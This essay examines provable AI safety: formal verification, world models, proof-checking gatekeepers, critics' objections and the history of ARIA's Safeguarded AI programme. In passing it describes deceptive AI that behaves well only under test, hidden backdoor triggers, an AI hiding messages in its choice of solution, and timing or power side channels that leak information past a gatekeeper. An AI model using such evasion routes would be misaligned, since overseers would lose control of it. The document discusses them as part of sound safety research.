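# Narrow domains as an answer to critics of provable AI safety

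## Provable safety and the objections to it

Provable safety is the aim of backing claims about the safety of AI systems with mathematical proofs. Its tools come from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which engineers describe a system exactly, state a requirement, and prove that the system meets it in every case the description allows. Alan Turing proved properties of a program in 1949, but the proposal to base AI safety on such proofs is recent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the best-known version its name. Its seventeen authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want developers of dangerous AI systems to have to show that those systems are safe, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already do. Critics replied within months that no such proof can cover a general-purpose AI, one that people can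 use for open-ended tasks, including conversation and independent action in many settings.

### A proof and a test

Suppose a conveyor belt has a motor at each end and tears if the motors run in opposite directions. Each motor has three settings (forward, reverse, off), so the pair has nine combinations, two of which tear the belt. The operator has six commands, one for each setting of each motor, and the control program blocks any command that would set one motor forward while the other is in reverse. To prove the program safe, an engineer checks that the starting state, with both motors off, is harmless, and then that each of the six commands, given in any of the seven harmless states, leaves the machine in a harmless state, which takes 42 checks. It follows by induction that no sequence of commands, however long, can make the motors run in opposite directions.

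A tester would instead try out series of commands and watch the belt. There are about 3.7 quadrillion possible series of just twenty commands, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than a century. Testers therefore try only a sample, and their results cover only the series they tried.

The proof can be correct and still fail to guarantee safety if the description it relies on is wrong. Suppose the description assumes that a motor stands still as soon as the program switches it off, but the motor actually coasts for two seconds. An operator who stops one motor and immediately reverses the other can then tear the belt.

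Dalrymple and colleagues think testing is too weak a basis for trusting advanced AI. They point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. An attacker can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger, and a deceptive system might recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. Even a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a self-driving car goes a million miles without intervention, it probably fails less than once per million miles, provided that other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test, and they may get more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The conclusion is also uncertain because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of a clean run.

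### Guaranteed safe AI, step by step

The proposal has three components and a fourth piece that connects them to the world. Suppose an AI system sets the coolant flow in a chemical plant that must stay below 60 degrees.

A safety guarantee holds relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings. An engineer uses the model to work out what could happen after any output of the AI, such as which temperatures could follow from a given valve setting and pump state. Without a world model, the engineer can only prove things about the AI's inputs and outputs, such as that it never closes valve 3 completely, but the people near the plant care about outcomes.

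The safety specification is the formal statement of which states or effects are acceptable. For the plant, it is a single inequality. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a specification is far harder to write for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and because people disagree about what counts as harm. One could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then somebody needs a reliable way to read the system's beliefs.

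The verifier checks a proof that the specification holds relative to the world model. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is enormously hard, and Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code.

That difference in difficulty makes the gatekeeper possible. A gatekeeper is a trusted checker that sits between an untrusted AI and the world and passes only outputs shown to meet the specification. Steve Omohundro, one of the seventeen authors, explained the division of labour in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence by his co-author Nora Ammann. The AI may compute anything, but it must hand over a solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the valve setting through only if the proof holds. ARIA (2024), the British research agency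 that funds Dalrymple's programme, uses the word somewhat differently, to mean an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

The design has two further safeguards. The first is a monitor that compares the plant's sensor readings with what the world model allows. If they disagree, a simple, trusted backup controller takes over. The second guards against an AI that hides a message or a trick in its choice among many acceptable solutions. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline, and its choice carries at most one bit of information. Where requiring a unique solution is too strict, she would accept a cap on how much information the choice can carry.

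This arrangement doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. The proof is about an output relative to a model, such as a proof that the modelled plant stays below 60 degrees with the valve at 40%. It doesn't cover the AI's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the system behaves, so it would hold even if the AI were confused or hostile. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a complement to the main design, in which developers replace neural networks in key modules with ordinary software that they can verify. The proof would then cover the component itself, but this approach removes the weights instead of reasoning about them.

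### How a rough model can support a firm guarantee

No world model matches the world exactly. Advocates of provable safety reply that a model doesn't have to, as long as all its errors overstate the risk.

In logic, a model is sound if everything derivable from it is true of the real system, and complete if everything true of the real system is derivable from it. Ammann argues that safety requires soundness but not completeness. Her example is a model that predicts the temperature will be less than 50, which can be accurate without specifying whether it will be 20 or 49.

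A model of this kind is a sound overapproximation: it allows all behaviour that can happen, and possibly some that never does. If *R* is the set of things the real plant can do, *M* the set the model allows, and *S* the set the specification accepts, then soundness means that *R* lies inside *M*. The verifier establishes that *M* lies inside *S*. Therefore *R* lies inside *S*, and the real plant is safe, even though nobody has worked out *R*. If the modelled ceiling is 50 and the permitted limit is 60, the proof succeeds. If the limit were 45, the proof would fail even if the real plant never went above 44, and the operators would have to refuse a safe valve setting. Caution in the model therefore reduces the plant's usefulness. But if the real plant can reach 62, *R* does not lie inside *M*, and the proof does not guarantee safety.

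The same technique covers things nobody can predict, including what people will do. The model can include a range of actions an operator might take, without forecasting which one, and the verifier then has to show that the specification holds for each of them. In the conveyor example, the fix is to let "off" mean "possibly still turning" for the first few seconds.

One of the main disagreements is over how widely sound overapproximation can be usefully applied. A model that allows every temperature is sound but useless. In a comment on Ammann's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer and critic, called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound approximations are feasible. Another commenter asked how one would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Hatfield-Dodds's dismissal seems too sweeping for a chemical plant with known physics, but for human psychology the burden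 of proof is plainly on the advocates.

Guarantees also differ in strength. A yes-or-no proof settles a statement outright, for example that two subsystems never operate at the same time. A proven bound is a ceiling on a probability under the model, such as "the chance that this subsystem goes above 15 degrees is at most 1%". An estimate may be too high or too low. Some estimates are proven to converge on a correct bound if the computation runs for long enough. Ammann counts these as a weaker kind of guarantee, but concedes that one cannot trust the figure at any given moment, since the computation may not yet have found some way for things to go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for humans to read. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, convergence in the limit is at levels 6 and 7, and a proven bound is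 at level 9. For strong guarantees they want level 8 or above, where one at least knows how much of the system's range of behaviour remains unchecked after a finite run.

If a world model might be wrong, a proof that a plan is safe in the model gives only a probability that the plan is safe in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan that a verifier has proved safe for *n* steps. One should then believe that the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for a hundred steps, 37% for a thousand, and practically zero for ten thousand. The actual probability may be higher, since a wrong model need not lead to an accident. The decline in the bound is one reason advocates favour short horizons with frequent re-verification. The argument's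 weak point is ε, which has to come from data and judgement about the world because no proof relative to the model can supply it.

### The critics' case

Ammann names two critiques as the most substantive she knows. One is an essay that Andrew Dickson published in August 2024, which sets out five limitations:

1. Proofs work on symbols, so any guarantee about an AI in the physical world will really be about a rough approximation of that world, and over a short period at best.
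2. Strong proofs will not be available for threats that are hard to model, and these include most or all of the threats people worry about most.
3. Guarantees about the real world would need detailed data on initial conditions, such as the state of a human body, that nobody will have in the near term.
4. AI will give major help with the hard parts, modelling and specification, only once it is superintelligent, if it does so at all, and by then the help comes too late.
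5. Someone who holds a proof about a machine cannot tell whether it describes the machine in front of them without intensive and continuous physical inspection.

These limitations are not equally strong. The third is the weakest, since a sound overapproximation can start from a range of possible conditions and does not need a complete measurement. Ammann fully accepts the first, that the guarantees are about a model, but disputes what follows from it. She says that Dickson treats total certainty and a mere estimate as the only options, when a proven bound lies between them. They disagree partly because Dickson was also answering bolder claims from 2023 than the ones she defends. The second limitation is the strongest. Ammann herself excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain in which to specify safety formally.

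The other critique is Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests whether programs have the properties their developers want. He likes formal verification and favours a portfolio of methods, but he objects to over-claiming. His first objection is that a model's weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small model of a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Verifiers also can't simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, because numerical bugs arise from the difference between the two.

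Advocates mostly agree with him on this. Ammann agrees in a footnote and adds that guarantees about large AI models are not a goal of guaranteed safe AI at all. Omohundro points to work that proves bounds on the behaviour of simpler networks, but accepts that it is unlikely to be practical for the systems of current interest, and says this is why he and his co-authors turned to gatekeepers. The objection is therefore correct, but it does not apply to the main proposal, which does not depend on a proof about the inner workings of a large language model.

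His next point is harder to answer. He says a world model only moves the problem, because the advocate now has to convince everyone that the model matches reality well enough. He would rather put the effort directly into threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. That is an advantage, though an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument seems weaker, because a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work, whereas an attacker needs only one.

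Finally, Hatfield-Dodds considers the idea of using AI to write verified tools and software in place of building generally capable AI. He is broadly in favour of the tools. As a substitute he thinks they fail, because explicit software will not beat machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so people will go on building general systems and somebody will have to deal with the risks of those. (He also doubts that AI kept as a mere tool would stay one.)

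Ammann answers that guarantees belong in bounded domains, such as power grids, verified software and secure hardware, where people understand the system well enough to describe its states, its inputs and the harms to avoid. Together, many narrow guarantees could protect the infrastructure that a rogue AI or a malicious human would attack, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems of this sort. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that provable safety is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI to argue that it is important, though often different advocates make the two arguments. His objection leaves open whether the narrow approach gives up the claim that made provable safety seem important, or whether guarantees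 about grids, code and chips can reduce the risk from general-purpose AI enough to justify it.

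## How the claims narrowed between 2023 and 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, advocates of provable safety moved from talking mostly about controlling superintelligent AI to mostly about power grids, supply chains and verified software. Depending on the advocate, this may mean that they withdrew a claim, that critics misread them from the start, or that narrow domains were always the first stage of a larger plan. Steve Omohundro set out narrow first steps in 2023 and kept the larger aim. Nora Ammann defends a smaller claim than the one in the 2024 paper she co-signed. ARIA gave up the hope that successful proofs in narrow domains would persuade the world to put all powerful AI behind gatekeepers.

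### What the advocates wrote

Omohundro and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made the boldest claims in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). They called their approach the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can and eventually does it better. They cited a survey of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The survey covers bioterrorism, automated warfare and AI that seeks power, and they wrote that provably safe systems "could counteract each of the risks they describe".

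Tegmark and Omohundro illustrated their proposal with one of the survey's scenarios, in which a terrorist group uses AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, spreads it with drones and publicizes the attack with bots. Under their proposal, every stage would require proof. The design AI would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, data centres wouldn't run uncertified programs, DNA synthesis machines and drones wouldn't operate without a proof of safety, and bots couldn't flood the media because posting would require proof of being human. The machines would enforce these rules through "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks a proof or a cryptographic signature before it lets a device act. To be sure that an AGI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons, people would have to run only versions that provably meet those requirements.

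In the same paper, Tegmark and Omohundro also listed narrower priorities. They wanted to start by securing nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run AGI, the factories that make those chips and the supply chains behind them. They put off the question of how to formalize a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" and listed problems that are easier to specify, such as keeping intruders without valid credentials out of a computer, protecting privacy and securing critical infrastructure. Solving these would be useful in itself and would also be a step towards an AGI that carries proofs of its own safety. Advocates were therefore interested in infrastructure before the critics arrived, but they later changed how they chose domains. In 2023 they put nuclear weapons and biolabs first because an attack on them would be so terrible, whereas their later lists mainly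 feature systems that scientists know how to model.

Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, given soon after the paper, was at least as ambitious. He wanted the laws of physics to make it impossible for even a superintelligent adversary to cause harm, and he argued that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug with no figures on its side effects. His demonstration was much smaller in scope, and he called it a toy example. He and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automated tool to turn what it had learned into ordinary Python code, and proved in Dafny, a language for writing programs with proofs, that the code adds any two numbers correctly.

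By November 2025 Tegmark had turned to verified code, in which an AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. This looks more like a choice of where to work first than a withdrawal from the 2023 plan, since verified code was already its middle step. Under that plan, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as code that carries its own proof, and hardware everywhere would then run only such code.

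Tegmark and Omohundro also signed the 2024 position paper, in which Dalrymple and colleagues defined the AI safety problem to include systems more intelligent than humans and proposed a family of strategies for solving it "in general". The world model in their definition has to cover every future effect of the AI and its surroundings that bears on the safety specification. This aim extends well beyond narrow domains, although Ammann's summary of the paper gives railways, passenger aviation and self-driving cars as current or near-future applications. It is normal for a position paper to combine a general aim with narrow examples, but the combination also let readers take away either one.

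The 2024 paper claimed less certainty than its 2023 predecessor. Tegmark and Omohundro had written of harm that is provably impossible. The larger group also accepted a bound on the probability of harm or, in hard cases, only an estimate that converges on such a bound. They allowed that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees, a passage that one of them quoted to a critic a few months later. They still held that a guarantee was needed, and the alternative to "the only path" that they mention, using automated tools to extract an understandable policy from a neural network, was already part of the 2023 plan.

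An exchange from August 2024 is the best evidence that narrow domains were meant as a first stage. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) had described a hopeful scenario for the following year, in which groups would adapt an openly available AI model to produce verified software and hardware, people would feed it their existing code, and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. In the comments, someone with a background in cryptography pointed out that Omohundro's examples of social safety were modest, since he had talked about making sure that prediction markets and voting schemes follow their rules. The commenter thought this seemed feasible but would do nothing about AI-created bioweapons, and asked how it could be an alternative to pausing AI development.

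Omohundro answered that any low level of ambition was "just for this initial stage". People can't fully trust a social contract unless provably correct software carries it out, and they can't trust the software unless it runs on hardware that nobody can break. The later stages he had in mind were as broad as anything from 2023, with absolute limits on the world's total computing power, on AI agency and on uncontrolled self-improvement. So he did not withdraw the general claim. (He also said that a pause would be great if it were possible, and that people should use any time it bought to work out provable safety.)

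His answer explains why hardware and software have to come first, but it doesn't show that the later stages will follow. Secure hardware could be necessary for a provably safe society without bringing anyone close to one. The commenter pointed out that cryptographers had needed decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler. Progress since then has been slower than in the hopeful scenario. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, wrote that formal methods were still a tool for specialists, and that AI models had reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in existing software. The slow progress shouldn't count too heavily against Goldhaber and Omohundro, who offered a scenario rather than a forecast, but the first stage is clearly not over.

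Ammann claims less than Omohundro does. In early 2025, she denied that the approach is a "full or general panacea" (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*) and set limits on it that the earlier papers don't have. One of these limits is on capability. She has in mind AI that is powerful enough to help rogue actors cause large-scale harm, but not powerful enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The upper limit makes sense because a world model built on known physics may leave out something that an AI with better physics could do, and then the model is no longer a sound overapproximation. But it narrows Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier claim that an AI can't do what is provably impossible, no matter how superintelligent it is.

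Ammann also thinks guaranteed safe AI works best in domains that are scientifically well understood and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development processes. She considers it less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their differences average out, as they largely do in a city's total electricity demand.

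Ammann has narrowed the claim's scope from a family of strategies for solving the problem in general to a method that fits some threat models and not others. She wrote for herself, not for her sixteen co-authors, and had no part in the 2023 paper. She attributes some of the criticism to misunderstanding, since guaranteed safe AI doesn't promise "100% safety" or try to give AI the right goals. That is a fair reading of the 2024 definition, but a less fair reply to everyone who had criticized provable safety, because Tegmark and Omohundro did use the words "never" and "impossible".

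In the dispute over DNA synthesis, it is hard to tell whether a critic misread the original claim or its proponents later withdrew it. Andrew Dickson had written that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, because predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply to critics, said that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system to determine which sequences are safe for humans. They assumed that something like a biosafety board would draw up a whitelist of safe sequences. The proof would only have to show that a rogue AI cannot make the machine produce a sequence that isn't on the list.

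A whitelist is consistent with the 2023 paper's requirement that synthesis machines have "a proof of safety", since the paper doesn't specify what kind. But the same sentence also requires a biochemical design AI to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, and a whitelist doesn't prove that. The board judges the biology, and the mathematics is used only to protect the machine. The claim therefore seems to have narrowed, although Omohundro presents the whitelist as what he meant all along and quite possibly remembers it that way.

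Ammann defended the more ambitious version in the post itself. She argued that one could compare every protein a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. This would rule out human infection without the need to simulate a body. She admitted that the test would also block some helpful gene therapies and is beyond current capabilities. Another advocate answered the same critic on the same page by denying that anybody had proposed to judge sequences.

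### Narrow when feasible, general when important

Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks advocates of provable safety avoid choosing between two versions of it by switching from one to the other as the argument requires. The first covers only closed systems that people understand well. It may be feasible, but it leaves out the general-purpose AI that made rigorous guarantees seem urgent. A version that covered general-purpose AI would matter enormously, but nobody knows how to write the world model or the safety specification. He also complains that advocates call ordinary safety work irresponsible and inadequate while offering their own approach as a complement to it.

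Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the group drafted the 2024 paper but declined an offer to co-author it, because he found it too enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of everything else. In the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, he nevertheless strongly supported the research as part of a diverse portfolio.

He concedes that the two arguments often come from different people, but finds this no less frustrating. His frustration is understandable, but the concession matters because if one advocate argues that narrow guarantees are feasible and another argues that general guarantees are necessary, neither has contradicted himself. A funder who hears both may still conclude that the feasible guarantees are enough to meet the need. Whether any one advocate has switched between the two claims depends on what that advocate argued.

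In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro argued that provable safety was feasible because AI was getting better at proving theorems. They didn't limit the claim to closed domains. A system from OpenAI had proved 56.5% of the theorems in a library called MetaMath in 2020, and a system from Meta had proved 82.6% of them in 2022. They added that people can precisely model physical, digital and even social systems. The argument is consistent, since it is as general as the claim it supports, but it isn't convincing. Better theorem proving makes it easier to find a proof once the model and the specification exist, but it doesn't supply a formal definition of lying or a model of a society. Ammann wrote in 2026, after several more years of fast progress in AI mathematics, that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

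Ammann argues in a single post that the approach fits narrow domains and that it helps with problems that are probably critical to humanity's survival. She connects the two partly through resilience, since secure infrastructure is harder for a rogue AI or a malicious human to attack. That is true without any proof about general-purpose AI, so the dilemma doesn't apply to this argument. Ammann isn't switching between two claims, though one can still doubt how much of the risk resilience removes.

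She also argues for containment. She describes guaranteed safe AI as safety engineering for AI at about level 4 on a scale introduced by the AI company Anthropic, which Dalrymple and colleagues take to mean roughly human-level intelligence. People would lock up such a system, use it to solve formally stated problems, and let out only answers that pass the gatekeeper. Again there is no contradiction, because a general AI would be giving narrow answers. But containment makes the world safer only to the extent that people use powerful AI this way, and most people want to talk to it and give it open-ended tasks. A commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work would survive a restriction to tasks with formally verifiable answers. Nobody who replied gave an estimate, though the importance of containment depends on that fraction more than on almost anything else.

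Omohundro and Tegmark deal with the remaining uses by forbidding the dangerous ones. In a comment under his post with Goldhaber, Omohundro told a critic that an AI that can't prove its program or control policy meets the safety requirements "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Tegmark wants a law, and in their joint paper they call for chips that won't run unproven code. This is a coherent way out of the dilemma. With a ban in force, dangerous uses without a proof don't happen, so proofs need to be feasible only for some uses.

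The critic replied that the ban would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every potentially dangerous use of AI. It would also have to hold almost everywhere, since the owners of one large data centre outside the scheme could run whatever they liked. Tegmark and Omohundro recognized this and called for global industry standards. Their general claim about safety therefore depends on political agreement as well as mathematics, and better proofs do little to bring about that agreement.

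Advocates disagree about how strong the claim is. In a comment on Ammann's post, a researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI described it as a few layers of "swiss cheese", meaning defences that each have holes but together may stop most threats, and concluded that "guaranteed safe AI" is therefore a misnomer. Another commenter objected that this description fits the whole portfolio of safety work, of which guaranteed safe AI is one part, but not guaranteed safe AI itself.

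### The charge of vaporware

Hatfield-Dodds also called the agenda "vaporware", a word for products that somebody announces and never delivers. He wanted to see a demonstration, and didn't think papers and posts full of details could replace one. (He had already bet against one of the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it.)

Another commenter thought the word was unfair because less than a year had passed since the position paper and about a year and a half since Tegmark and Omohundro's. No researcher that the commenter knew of had promised significant projects for 2024, and several had chosen to clarify the concepts first and wait for AI tools that could write proofs and formal specifications. ARIA and others were also funding many projects that "should serve as tests". The commenter acknowledged that no compelling demonstration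 existed yet.

That was a reasonable answer in early 2025, and it implied that the funded projects would eventually answer the sceptics. The largest of these was ARIA's, and within about eighteen months ARIA had cancelled the parts that would have tested the original idea most directly.

### Safeguarded AI, 2024 to 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. As ARIA recalls its original thesis from early 2024, the programme would first show that frontier AI can do economically valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, then use those demonstrations to help build a consensus that powerful AI should only operate through gatekeepers. On this thesis, narrow proofs matter for general safety if they change how the world deploys general AI, which directly answers the complaint Hatfield-Dodds later made.

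ARIA has since described the goal as a new "deployment API" with far less risk than the general-purpose chat API. An API is the interface through which other software uses an AI model. A chat API lets a customer ask for anything in ordinary language and returns free text. With a deployment API, a grid operator might submit a formally stated scheduling problem and get back a schedule with a guarantee. In June 2025 ARIA compared the arrangement to a secure production facility that contains frontier AI and produces narrower AI applications guaranteed safe in their contexts of use. ARIA, too, had therefore planned on narrow products from early on.

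The work had three parts. Some teams would build tools for modelling and proof, one organization would do the machine learning, and others would test the results in real applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced in April that nine British teams would work on applications. One Oxford team wanted to use AI agents that learn to act together to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Grid operators have so far avoided such agents because they come with no safety guarantees. Another Oxford team studied AI for business processes. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA planned to choose two to four application areas in July 2026 and to have deployable products or real pilots in them by the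 end of 2027.

ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme first. It had opened a preliminary call on 2 April 2025, under which it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. On 25 June it invited bids for a single award of £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget. The winner had to be a non-profit based in Britain, with world-class cybersecurity and at least £3.6 million from other funders. Companies could take part only through a separate non-profit. Applications were due on 1 October 2025, and ARIA stopped the selection close to that date.

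ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with programme director David Dalrymple, publicly explained on 28 November ARIA's earlier decision to drop the £18 million award. Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues that he would probably select no winner, and one of them asked why they didn't stop right then. The reason he gave was that every frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary frontier models would soon have, by default, many of the abilities the award was meant to pay for.

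Dalrymple also named the demonstration he now favoured, a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, which exposes them to attack. A verified firewall would protect those connections, but it offers a different guarantee from the original plan, in which a grid operator would get a proof that an AI's decisions keep the grid within safe limits. The firewall proof would show that certain attacks on the network can't get through, but not whether the AI's decisions are good.

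In the first half of 2026 ARIA cancelled the second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, which would have led to working products. Teams from the first round could finish their projects as scheduled, and ARIA considered extensions for a small number of them. The programme had rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, and ARIA now considered that hypothesis false. This explanation damages the original idea more than ARIA's earlier one did. A safer interface helps only if dangerous models can't be reached any other way, and an attacker who can download an equally powerful model will not use the gatekeeper.

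Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, gave another reason in the revised thesis of May 2026, writing that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and made the resilience of society its main aim. The work starts with cybersecurity, and energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools improve. ARIA has left open whether it will hold another call for applications in 2027.

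This is the clearest withdrawal in the record. ARIA withdrew its view of how the world would adopt the technology, having expected narrow demonstrations to lead to a general rule for deploying AI. Without that rule, the case for the programme rests on resilience, better oversight of AI-run research, and economic benefits, which ARIA hopes will reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year in each application domain. Those benefits may well justify £59 million, but they are a different and smaller reason than the one from 2024.

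ARIA's stated reasons for the cancellations don't include a failed proof. ARIA is explaining its own decisions, so some caution is in order, but the explanation seems credible. It cancelled the machine-learning award before anyone had started the work, and the product stage before it began, so neither had had a chance to fail. It would also hardly have put the £18 million into more formal methods if it had lost faith in them. Sceptics therefore can't cite the cancellations as a refutation, but the cancellations did remove the most direct test of guarantees in working physical systems. Advocates accused of promoting vaporware can no longer point to the products that ARIA's teams were going to deliver, though they can still point to the first-round projects and to whatever comes out of cybersecurity.

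ARIA is also more open in the new thesis about its dependence on well-behaved AI. It still assumes that nobody has to trust AI agents blindly, but it acknowledges that their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. A gatekeeper that checks proofs can cope with a hostile AI, but safety is harder to ensure when AI also helps people write the world models and specifications, because a proof checker won't detect an error in the specification it is given. Ammann had warned against fully automating the modelling for this reason in her reply to critics.

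The first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026. Ammann said £20 million was available and asked for teams to build and verify security-critical software in eight-week cycles, while an independent team of attackers tries to break it. In its first months this gives sceptics something close to what Hatfield-Dodds wanted, a product that outsiders can attack, though for computers rather than grids. By October ARIA was funding eight such projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

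ARIA opened a further call on 4 September 2026 and is taking applications on a rolling basis. It wants three to six more building teams, at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. The deadline for the current batch is 31 October, and applicants will hear back on 30 November. As of early October, ARIA has made no awards from this call, and it has reserved the right to make none.

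## What makes a domain suitable for a guarantee

ARIA hopes to extend its work from software to energy, transport and medical devices, but its success depends on how well people can describe each of these domains. Ammann says a domain should rest on solid science and chaotic dynamics shouldn't dominate it. This test is sensible but too general to settle whether a given bridge, program or car qualifies. It helps to define a bounded domain by six conditions that engineers can check before they attempt a proof.

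### Six conditions

To guarantee a system's safety, engineers have to know how it behaves to within a stated error. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends simplified models by citing a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the developers approximated with three extra springs. The robot now beats most people. But as Ammann says, the approximation has no certified error bound, so it can't support a proof. Even if it is excellent on average, it may be badly wrong about an unusual shot.

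Operators must also be able to measure the system's state. A typical proof shows that an action is safe from any state in a given region. If operators can't tell whether the system is in that region, the proof is still correct, but they don't know when to rely on it.

The harms have to be expressible as forbidden states. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely do this when designing controllers, requiring that a robot avoid collisions or that a drone stay within a safe region. Where harm is harder to define, engineers end up proving only something close to what they wanted. Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical computing, write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that the city of San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. A taxi that blocks a fire engine hasn't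 hit anything, so a proof that it never causes a collision doesn't cover the harm.

The fourth condition is a complete list of inputs and outputs, meaning every way in which the system and its surroundings can affect each other. A designer might miss some outputs. A commenter on Ammann's post gave the example of an AI that may only answer yes or no, but could still send much more than one bit per answer by varying how long it takes to answer or how much power it uses.

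Engineers also need to specify what kind of attacker they have in mind. Omohundro explained in a comment on the same post that a proof about the software is enough if an adversary can attack only through the intended digital channels. If the adversary can tamper with the machine, the proof also needs a model of the physical device. Failure rates depend on the attacker too, because a fault that happens by accident once in a billion operations is no longer rare if an attacker knows how to trigger it.

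Finally, the domain needs a safe fallback for when the model turns out to be wrong. A conveyor belt can stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that shutting down a nuclear plant completely can be complex and require expert operators. Without a fallback, a monitor that detects an error in the model can do little more than sound an alarm.

### How much anyone has to measure

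Dickson thinks the second condition is much harder to meet than advocates admit. He wrote that a guarantee would need "sufficiently detailed and complete initial conditions data" about the relevant parts of the world. His main example is predicting what a new virus would do to a human body. When Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data came to 1.4 petabytes.

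Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They say that people must infer such facts from observations and make conservative allowances for what remains unknown, but this describes the task more than it solves it.

Ammann replies that complete data would be critical only for a model that predicts a single exact future. A bound has to be accurate but not exact. Suppose a chemical plant has a temperature limit of 60 degrees, its thermometer reads 50 and is accurate to within one degree, and the temperature can't rise by more than half a degree a minute. An operator can then know, without measuring the position of every molecule, that the plant will be at 56 degrees at most after ten minutes, which is below the limit.

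Suppose instead that the plant is chaotic and the initial error of one degree doubles every minute. After ten minutes the error is 1,024 degrees, and the bound is useless. Even if the temperature would otherwise stay at 50, the guarantee lasts only about three minutes and twenty seconds, the time the error takes to grow to ten degrees. A thermometer a thousand times more accurate would add only about ten minutes. So Ammann is right about systems in which errors grow slowly or die out, and Dickson is right about those in which they multiply. They disagree less about the mathematics than about how many important problems involve systems in which errors stay manageable.

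The virus is a harder case. Ammann's test of whether a virus can enter human cells needs far less data than a simulated body, since it models only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius for each pair of proteins. But the test also flags useful therapies and drugs. To allow many more of them, Ammann suggests preparing antibodies against each suspect protein and refusing to synthesize only the sequences that no antibody can neutralize. Public safety would then depend on detecting an outbreak and making the antibodies in time, which a proof about cell membranes doesn't guarantee.

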